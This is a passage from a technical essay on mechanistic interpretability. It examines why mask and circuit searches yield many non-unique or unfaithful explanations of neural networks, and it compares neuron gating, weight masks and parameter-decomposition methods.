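3. Use these 0s and 1s as the inputs to the next layer, and repeat.
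4. If several gates fit a neuron, follow each one as a separate reading. If none fits, drop the reading.

The 85 subnetworks had 536 consistent readings each on average, or about 45,500 in total.

One neuron in a second XOR network can be read as either of two logic gates. Its activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are 1. With a cut-off of 0.321, the neuron is a NOR gate, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 0. With a cut-off of −0.003, it is a NAND gate, which gives 0 only if both inputs are 1. Both readings lead to a correct formula for XOR. The subnetwork that contains this neuron has only five neurons but 24 readings.

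These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Much of the ambiguity comes from reducing the neuron's three levels of activation to two values, and a description that kept all three would be compatible with both gates. The 85 subnetworks may also include near-duplicates, since two subnetworks are counted separately even if they differ only by a connection that changes no answer.

In a second test, which is harder to dismiss, Méloux and colleagues started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could be storing each algorithm's intermediate results. They copied the neurons' values from a run on one input into a run on another, then checked whether the network's output matched what the algorithm would give after the same swap. They found 159 locations that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. So even intervening on the network didn't determine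 which algorithm it was running.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of gate readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. No network had exactly one gate reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one location. The true numbers of readings are higher because the search covered only subnetworks that left out more than 30% of the network's components.

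Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that spare capacity causes some of the ambiguity. But ambiguity remained in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone, with three neurons each, contained 3,209 subnetworks that reproduced those layers' part of the computation.

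### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation only needs to predict what a network does and help people control it. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

This is a good reply when the explanations agree on everything the user wants to know. An engineer who needs a smaller network for a fixed set of inputs can take any of the 85 subnetworks. But someone who wants to edit the network has to choose which neurons to change, and that choice depends on which subnetwork they use. An auditor has a similar problem if two subnetworks agree on the test data but not elsewhere.

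Choosing the smallest subnetwork doesn't obviously help identify the mechanism. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation because it has one more node, and report that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

### Different circuits in the same language model

Language models are too large for anyone to check every subnetwork, but researchers can search for alternative circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) learned a mask over the connections between GPT-2's components, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. They then learned a second mask with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. Each resulting circuit chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. The first had 1,158 connections and the second had 1,289, but they shared only 96, a Jaccard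 index of 4.1%.

Going by the published sizes, the circuits overlapped about twice as much as chance would predict, although Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46 connections, for an index of 1.9%.

The two circuits may also be less independent than they look. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first circuit, accuracy was 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The remaining model still contained 93% of the second circuit, which works perfectly alone. Either the second circuit needs the 96 connections it shares with the first, or other parts of the model interfere with it unless the mask removes them. If other parts interfere, the second circuit could do the task alone without being the mechanism the full model uses.

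Some evidence suggests an essential core. Across 20 searches that differed only in their random starting values, 20 connections appeared every time, though we would expect none by chance. With the penalty on reuse, 11 connections still appeared in all 20 circuits and were over 90% accurate on their own. Three of those 11 were 86.7% accurate on their own. When Chen and colleagues removed these three from circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52%. New searches that could not use the three found no circuit above 80% on the full task.

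However, no single connection appears to be indispensable. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, although removing any two cut it to about 31%. The searches also found good circuits without the three connections when each circuit had to handle only one order of the names. This task has many sufficient circuits, most of which seem to rely on a small, partly redundant core of connections.

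A mask also has more alternatives when it only has to get one answer right. With Bhaskar and colleagues' method for masking connections, circuits trained only to pick the right name had Jaccard indices as low as 0.06, while circuits trained to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word had indices of at least 0.34.

Circuits with different connections can perform the same computation. Makou and colleagues found 75 circuits by giving models a copying task with words of different frequencies. The circuits for rare and common words looked specialised, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. A core shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. As a control, they trained small models to follow two rules that used different components, and the same tests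 detected the difference.

They also found that a lenient test can make a circuit look much better than it is. Accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, instead of only the connections the search had selected. Neuron masks are lenient in this way because they keep all the connections among the neurons they select.

A single task can involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) varied a task's wording, for example by switching between active and passive sentences or adding a third person. A circuit found on one variant was faithful to another in fewer than half of the pairs. So we need to test each mask on the other's inputs before we treat two masks as two mechanisms, or one mask as the mechanism for a whole task.

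### How removed neurons can cancel out

Even if a search always returned the same mask, the masked network might not work like the full one. Suppose that a network's output is

y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

and that h₂ and h₃ happen to be equal on all the data for some task. The table compares the full output with what remains when we set some neurons to zero.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Full output | Only h₁ kept | Only h₂ removed |
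|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task, first | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Task, second | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Task, third | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A mask that keeps only h₁ reproduces every task output exactly, so h₁ is sufficient. If we remove h₁ instead, the output is h₂ − h₃, which is zero on every task input, so h₁ is also necessary. But the full network's output also depends on h₂ and h₃, as the new input shows. The mask doesn't reveal this because it removes both neurons together.

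Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a stricter rule to catch such cases. Every subset that contains the important parts must reproduce the output, so if we can remove two parts together but not separately, both count as important. The mask that keeps only h₁ fails this rule because the subset {h₁, h₃} gives the wrong answer on the first two task inputs.

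It is reasonable to call h₁ the right explanation for this task if the claim covers only the task data, since the other two neurons never affect the answer there. The problem gets worse when the mask covers thousands of neurons. Training can then find sets of neurons that the model does use for the task, but whose removal produces errors that happen to cancel.

### Drori's replication

In February 2026, Drori tested whether this kind of failure occurs in practice. Drori trained small weight-sparse transformers on simple stories, then pruned them with a close copy of the algorithm Gao and colleagues had used on Python code. The difference was that removed nodes output zero instead of their average. The resulting circuits were small and looked easy to interpret. Drori then compared them with the full models in four ways.

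Drori tested pruning on a nonsense version of a pronoun task. In the real task, the model continues a sentence such as "when Leo ran," with "he" or "she", depending on the name. In the nonsense version, the correct answer is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a rule that a well-trained language model would not follow. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy, while the real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

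The larger circuit for the nonsense task is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that pruning finds real behaviour more easily than invented behaviour. The nonsense rule also depends on whether a name is male or female, which the model already represents, so the mask only had to connect that information to different words. But 30 nodes is a very small circuit, and a reader who saw only its size and accuracy might conclude that the model follows the nonsense rule.

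Zhang found the same problem in a vision transformer by training a mask to make the model give one class's label to images of an unrelated class. The masked model did so for new images with 92.9% accuracy, using 19% of the nodes. Masks trained on ordinary labels can also correct a model's mistakes, in which case they can't faithfully explain those mistakes. In one heavily pruned model, they distinguished a class from the others with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the model itself.

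The circuit for "he" and "she" uses one attention head, which in the full model attends mainly from the last word to the name. In the pruned model, it attends equally to every earlier word because the mask has removed all its query and key nodes. The circuit still works because its remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and only weakly to other words. Someone reading the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to look for the name, even though the full model does look for it.

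**Nodes that changed meaning.** A node's activation depends on its inputs, so removing other nodes can change what it responds to. Drori gives three examples:

- One node is positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned one.
- Another indicates the gender of the first name in a sentence, but only in the pruned model. In the full model, its value on the last word doesn't depend on that name.
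- A third distinguishes questions from statements, again only after pruning.

The first example may be fairly harmless. In both models, the node's activation is higher for male names than for female ones, and the difference between the models could come from removing another node that fires on all names. The other two examples are more serious, because the function a reader would assign to the node doesn't exist in the full model.

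**Failure on new sentences.** In the last test, each sentence names two people, and the model must choose "him" or "her" to match the first. Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could follow either the correct rule of matching the first name or the shortcut of choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender.

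The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender sentences, so it can't have relied mainly on the shortcut. Drori pruned the model 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, so they implemented only the shortcut.

The shortcut may still be part of what the full model does. The model was right somewhat more often on opposite-gender sentences (89%), as we would expect if the shortcut helped a little whenever it agreed with the main rule. A mask could then keep the shortcut and remove the main rule. This test also connects the two problems, because the same procedure run with different seeds produced circuits that make opposite predictions about new inputs.

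### What replaces a removed neuron

Gao and colleagues defended using averages for ablation, arguing that unusual internal values seldom help a circuit. That is reasonable for a single randomly chosen ablation. But learning a mask involves trying very many ablations and keeping those that work, which selects for the cases where unusual values help.

The values that replace the removed neurons partly determine how much freedom the search has. In the example above, some replacement values expose the cancelling pair and others don't.

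| Replacement for h₂ and h₃ | What remains of h₂ − h₃ | Does the test expose the pair? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 − 0 | No |
| Each neuron's average over the task data | 4/3 − 4/3 | No |
| Both values from the same other task input | 2 − 2 or 0 − 0 | No |
| Values from two task inputs chosen separately | Sometimes 2 − 0 or 0 − 2 | Yes |

Averages cancel just as well as zeros here. Drawing each value separately works because it breaks the link between the two neurons.

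Drori found that zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss, so adopted it early on. In hindsight, Drori suspects that mean ablation would have been more faithful, although it left about 100 nodes in the circuit for choosing "he" or "she". Zero ablation looks better when circuits are judged only by size and accuracy, even if it is less faithful.

The replacement value can also affect how stable the result is. ACDC, an automated method from 2023, removes connections one at a time if doing so changes the output only slightly. Chen and colleagues varied the order in which it tried the attention heads, which should not matter. When removed connections carried values from an altered prompt, 29% of the connections that appeared in any circuit appeared in every circuit. When they carried zero, only 4% did, and the average circuit was about six times as large.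 Zero ablation produced smaller circuits in Drori's experiments but larger ones here, so no simple correction will make sizes from different ablations comparable.

### Normalisation can amplify a small circuit

Transformers repeatedly rescale their internal values to a standard size, a step called layer normalisation, so a small circuit can produce a strong answer. Suppose the full model writes 2 units towards the right answer and its internal values have an overall size of 10. After normalisation, the signal is 2/10 = 0.2. A mask that keeps a fifth of the signal leaves 0.4 units. But if the mask also shrinks the overall size to 2, the normalised signal is still 0.4/2 = 0.2, and the circuit looks as good as the whole model. At the original size of 10, the signal would be only 0.04.

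Drori found that pruning shrank the values before the last normalisation. As a test, Drori froze the normalisation scales, so the pruned model divided by the numbers the full model would have used. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Freezing also made circuits from the larger of two models generalise better to same-gender sentences, and circuits from the smaller model generalise worse. Drori still regards frozen scales as the right choice in principle, but they evidently don't solve the whole problem.

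Freezing the scales also caused trouble in vision transformers. When Zhang froze them for masks trained without frozen scales, accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points in the dense model. Training new masks with frozen scales was unstable, because an average value can be far larger than the value it replaces, and dividing by the old scale then makes the numbers overflow. Nine circuits ended up with no nodes. Zhang therefore divided by the larger of the full model's scale and the current one, which prevents amplification without causing overflow.

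Limiting amplification affects Zhang's main comparison. With the limit, circuits in pruned vision transformers were slightly larger than those in the dense model. Without it, they looked slightly smaller, but that difference was within the margin of error.

Ghasemlou's network can have the same problem without any normalisation, because larger gains on the open neurons can make up for what the closed ones used to contribute. The final scale that Gao and colleagues fit to the model's outputs allows some of the same compensation in their circuits. An experimenter can test how much a mask depends on this compensation by returning every gain and scale to its original value and measuring accuracy again.

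### Removing random or hostile subsets

Another way to catch cancelling errors is to vary what the mask removes. Bushnaq and colleagues do this during training, after splitting the weight matrices of a small language model into 38,912 simple pieces. Each piece reads one direction in a layer's input and writes one direction in its output. An auxiliary network estimates how important each piece is for each token, from 0 to 1. The method may then set a piece's strength anywhere between its importance and 1, and the output should hardly change. A piece with an importance of 0 can therefore have any strength from 0 to 1, while one with an importance of 1 must stay intact.

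They choose the strengths partly at random and partly with an adversary, which uses gradients to find the strengths that damage the output most. In the three-neuron example, if h₂ and h₃ have strengths a and b, the output on task data is h₁ + (a − b)h₂. Random strengths between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, which is enough to expose the problem. An adversary would maximize the error by setting a = 1 and b = 0.

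The adversary matters more when many small errors can add up. Suppose a network has 100 pairs of neurons whose effects cancel, and removing one neuron of a pair changes the output by 0.02. If we keep or remove each neuron at random, the errors mostly offset one another and the total is typically about 0.14. An adversary can choose which neuron to remove from each pair so that all the errors have the same sign, for a total of 2.

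The model's prediction loss was between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the important pieces on (about 205 per token on average), 2.84 with random strengths, and 2.71 for the original model. The next table shows how far the adversary could push the output from the original, measured by the KL divergence between their predicted probabilities, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical.

| Steps the adversary takes | KL divergence |
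|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is somewhat robust to about 20 steps and clearly not to 160. They don't think complete robustness would necessarily be desirable. With the 100 pairs, for example, an adversary can add up the noise until it overwhelms a faithful circuit, even if each pair adds only a little. To limit this, their evaluation makes the adversary use one pattern for a whole batch of text, so it can't tailor the damage to each input. There is no agreed number of steps that a circuit must survive, so a claim that it survives adversarial removal means little unless it states how strong the adversary was.

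### Other remedies and their difficulties

Several groups have proposed keeping only the parts of a circuit that reappear when the search changes. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes the same map of a model's connections under many settings and keeps those that survive every time. In two language models with one to two billion parameters, the surviving circuit was about 40 times smaller than the union of all the circuits and explained the output about as well. *Certified Circuits* (2026) adds provable stability guarantees to existing search methods. Its circuits used up to 41% fewer neurons than ordinary ones and were up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of data.

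Agreement between searches is useful evidence, but relying on it can miss a real mechanism or support a flawed one. If a network has two copies of a mechanism and different searches find different copies, keeping only the connections that appear in every run will discard both. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping connections that appear in most runs instead. And if all the searches exploit the same weakness, such as normalisation, they will all find the same flawed circuit.

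A more direct remedy is to train the mask on the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, as Zhang does. Training then doesn't reward a circuit for correcting those mistakes, but the circuit could still reach the same decisions by a different route from the model's. Two of Zhang's runs that presented the images in the same order produced circuits of similar size, but their nodes had a Jaccard index of only 0.65, so Zhang compares circuits by size and not by which nodes they contain.

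Testing on a different kind of input, as Drori did with same-gender sentences, can rule out a particular shortcut only if someone thinks of it first. The two candidate rules were easy to see in that case, but for most behaviour of a large model the candidates would not be.

Drori also tried to score faithfulness by removing nodes from the full model one at a time, ranking them by the damage, and counting how many of the top 20 the circuit contained. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no obvious meaning, so they might only keep the model's internal values in their usual range, as a constant would. Drori therefore doubts that this score measures the right thing. Requiring a circuit to withstand random replacements at every node might be too strict for a similar reason.

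Drori blames the pruning algorithm for these failures and says they reveal little about whether training models with sparse weights is a good idea. Drori thinks the natural next step is to agree on a measure of faithfulness, change the pruning algorithm to satisfy it, and then check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones. The results don't refute the circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand. Their account of bracket counting correctly predicted new mistakes in the full, unmasked model, the kind of test that Drori's shortcut circuits failed.

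## Whether single neurons are the right units to gate

Even with a stricter test of removal, gating neurons can isolate a function only if that function occupies whole neurons, and there are good reasons to think that many functions don't.

### Three features in two neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a colour or whether a noun is plural. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that some neurons respond to a single feature, but that this seems rare in large language models. One explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature is represented by a pattern of activity across neurons, called a direction, and the directions overlap.

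Suppose two ReLU neurons, D and E, have to represent three features, and usually only one feature is present at a time. Feature 1 sets D to 1, feature 2 sets E to 1, and feature 3 sets both to 1. The next layer can tell them apart:

- Feature 1: ReLU(D − E)
- Feature 2: ReLU(E − D)
- Feature 3: ReLU(D + E − 1)

The table shows which feature the next layer detects under each mask that leaves a neuron on.

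| Feature present | D, E | Both on | Only D on | Only E on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 2 | None | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

With only D on, the next layer still detects feature 1, but it also falsely detects feature 1 when feature 3 is present. Detecting feature 3 requires both neurons, and leaving both on keeps the other two features as well. So no on/off pattern isolates a single feature. A threshold gate can't do it either, because D's pre-activation is 1 for both feature 1 and feature 3, so any threshold on D passes both or blocks both.

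The drawback of this arrangement is interference. If features 1 and 2 are both present, D and E are both 1, and the next layer detects feature 3 instead. This does little harm if features 1 and 2 rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition. They trained networks to compress a list of features x into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and then recover it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). With 20 features and 5 numbers, a network stored only the five most important features when all of them were always present. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. Without the ReLU, superposition never occurred. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

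Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary by Neel Nanda that makes the same distinction. If two features have the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), both neurons respond to both features, although there are as many neurons as features. As with superposition, neuron gates can't separate the two features, but a change of coordinates would separate them exactly.

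### Neurons as wires

Csordás and colleagues masked weights because different functions can share neurons that act only as "wires". In an LSTM, for example, the current input and the network's own state both control the same gating neurons, but through different weights.

The same is true of D, which receives feature 1 through one weight and feature 3 through another. Switching off the two weights that carry feature 3 into D and E removes that feature and leaves the others intact, which no neuron mask can do.

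Csordás and colleagues also restricted their masks to on and off, because a continuous mask could rescale the weights and so change what the network computes. TauGate's gains can change the computation in the same way, although each one rescales a whole neuron rather than individual weights.

Weight masks have so many switches that, like supermasks, they can more easily build a function the network never had. The network that Csordás and colleagues trained to add and multiply has 4 million weights between two adjacent layers of 2,000 neurons. A table of the last two digits of every sum would take about 66,000 bits (10,000 pairs of numbers at 6.6 bits each). A neuron mask over all five layers has only 10,000 on/off switches, so it couldn't store such a table by itself, while a weight mask between just two layers could store about 60. This is only an upper limit and doesn't show that the masks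 stored anything, but it makes the random-network control more important for weight masks than for neuron masks.

Gating weights instead of neurons doesn't avoid superposition either. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* rewrites a one-layer model as direct connections between its tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. The model has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million such connections, which share 256 channels, so some of them are side effects of the sharing. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by just 0.01. The strongest connection from the token "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so it can only make predictions worse. A large weight is therefore poor evidence that the network benefits from it.

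### The case for neurons

Some neurons are easy to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes early studies that found single neurons in recurrent networks tracking quotes, brackets and the length of a line.

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons underrated neurons because they used the MLP's outputs instead of its activations. An MLP block computes its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce its output. Earlier work on circuits treated the coordinates of that output as the neurons. Those coordinates aren't special, because we could rotate them and undo the rotation in the weights applied to them. The activation function, however, acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with neurons during training.

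They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of sentence in which a verb must agree with its subject. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should be followed by "have" rather than "has". For each kind, they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose neurons and 40 new pairs to test them. They scored each neuron by its estimated effect on the model's preference for the right verb, kept the highest-scoring neurons, and fixed the rest at their average values.

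Circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs that performed as well, but somewhat larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. The gap between neurons and sparse-autoencoder features closed when Arora and colleagues changed the scoring method. The original method averages gradients over ten steps between the two sentences in a pair. The new one, RelP, takes a single gradient after replacing the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations for the given input. RelP produced the 200-neuron circuits mentioned in the first section, so part of the neurons' apparent disadvantage came from the method used to find them.

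They also traced how the model answers questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 important neurons and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, in six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activity changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron could make the model name the state instead of its capital.

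This is good evidence that neurons can be useful units, but sparsity on one task doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning. If a feature's direction were spread over 200 polysemantic neurons, keeping those 200 would also preserve performance on the task. The test wouldn't show what else they do, so removing them to edit out the behaviour might damage other abilities. The connections are also much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to recover just over 80% of the performance. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

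### Letting training choose the units

Parameter decomposition splits a weight matrix into a sum of learned components and gates those components instead of neurons or single weights. A component that reads the direction v and writes the direction u adds u(v · x) to the layer's output for an input x. Bushnaq and colleagues tested components like these against an adversary.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) points out that the weights alone don't determine the components. Suppose a layer doubles each of its two inputs. We could split it into one component for each input, or into one component that reads and writes (1, 1) and another that reads and writes (1, −1). Both pairs add up to the same matrix. But if every input vector is a multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1), the second split needs only one component at a time, while the first always needs two. So the data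 can favour one decomposition over another.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, turn this idea into a training method:

1. Write each frozen weight matrix as a sum of components. There may be more components than the matrix has rows or columns.
2. For each component, train a very small network that takes v · x and predicts an importance g between 0 and 1.
3. Set the component's strength to g + (1 − g)r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1.
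4. Run the network with these strengths and compare its output with the original network's.

The training loss has four terms:

L = L_weights + β₁ · L_output + β₂ · L_layer + β₃ · Σ gᵖ

L_weights measures how far the components' sum is from the original weights. L_output is the change in the network's output when every layer has random strengths. L_layer is the same change when only one layer at a time has them, and it is less noisy. The last term, with p above zero, pushes every importance towards zero, so an importance should stay high only if weakening the component would change the output.

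### Toy networks with known answers

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested the method on small networks whose structure they mostly knew in advance. Several are versions of Elhage and colleagues' compression network, in which each feature should have its own component.

| Network | Expected components | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 | 5, with the right directions and 99% of the right length on average |
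| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 40 | Right directions, 101% of the right length |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions, plus a middle layer that copies its input | 5, plus 2 for the copying | 7 |
| 100 functions in 50 neurons | 100 in the input weights | 100, one for each function |

In the first network, the method had 20 components available and shrank the other 15 to almost nothing.

The last network is the most relevant to neuron gates. It computes x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, using several neurons for each function and each neuron for several functions. A neuron mask couldn't separate these functions, but the learned components did. The method also worked when the neurons were spread over two or three layers.

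However, nobody knew the right answer beforehand for that network's output weights. An older method had split them into about 100 parts, whereas this one found 50 components that act together as a single part. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey give reasons to prefer their answer, but the toy network isn't an independent test of which answer is right. The result also depends on β₃. If β₃ is too low, several components become important for the same function, and if it is too high, importances fall well below 1 and the output weights split apart. Choosing β₃ is much harder for a network whose structure nobody knows.

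### Larger models

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues extended the method to the language model described in the previous section and added the adversary that searches for damaging removals. They also added a penalty on components that are important for many tokens, because two unrelated mechanisms can merge into one component.

About 10,000 of the 38,912 available components were in use. Bushnaq and colleagues then varied the number available from half to four times the original, and the number in use, counted a different way, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Methods that learn a dictionary of activity patterns used more patterns as their dictionaries grew. The stable count suggests that the components reflect something about the network as well as the researcher's settings.

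Some components are also spread across several of the model's built-in units. For example, the model's tendency to attend to recent tokens depends largely on one query component and one key component. Both span several attention heads, so a mask over whole heads couldn't isolate this behaviour.

The decomposition still loses a lot. With only the important components on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8% to 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues also conceded in an online discussion that the method would struggle to separate circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token.

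Cao, Pruinelli and Thai developed a method for larger models and tested it on one weight matrix in each of three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each component has a hard gate that opens when a matching feature, learned from the model's activity, is above zero. Training requires the open components to reproduce that matrix's output rather than the whole model's.

They compared the methods by giving a language model four examples on which a component was active and one from another component, and asking it to find the odd one out. With components from Gemma 2 2B, it succeeded 62% of the time using their method and 20% of the time, no better than chance, using Bushnaq and colleagues' method. Bushnaq and colleagues had tested their method on a much smaller model, where its components did about as well on a similar test as those of standard dictionary methods, so the poor result on Gemma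 may reflect the difficulty of scaling the method up.

The newer method's components are easier to interpret, but there is less evidence that the model uses them separately. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai left out the losses that test random and adversarial removals, because those losses had mixed or negative effects on their results.

### Components compared with threshold gates

The table compares TauGate with the 2025 version of parameter decomposition.

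| | TauGate | Stochastic parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| What the gate controls | The output of one neuron | A learned component of a weight matrix |
| What sets the gate | Whether the neuron's pre-activation exceeds τ | A small learned function of v · x |
| What training rewards | Accuracy on the new task | Matching the frozen network's output with few important components |
| How training tests removal | It doesn't | It weakens unimportant components by random amounts, in many combinations |

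The two gates are similar. A neuron's incoming weights are a component that writes only to that neuron, and for this component v · x is the pre-activation without the bias. TauGate in effect fixes the components in advance, one per neuron, and learns only the threshold at which each one switches on.

The difference in training matters more for interpretation. TauGate can close a gate because doing so improves accuracy on rotated digits, even if the frozen network relied on that neuron. Parameter decomposition penalizes lowering a component's importance unless the network's original output is preserved. Bushnaq and colleagues think that masks trained in the usual way are very unlikely to withstand adversarial removal, because they are trained on only one pattern of removal, the mask itself.

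Ghasemlou's network is small enough to make comparing the two approaches practical. Gating neurons would lose little if most components that matter for rotated digits each wrote to a single neuron. But if those components wrote to many neurons and shared them with components for upright digits, no thresholds could cleanly separate the two orientations.
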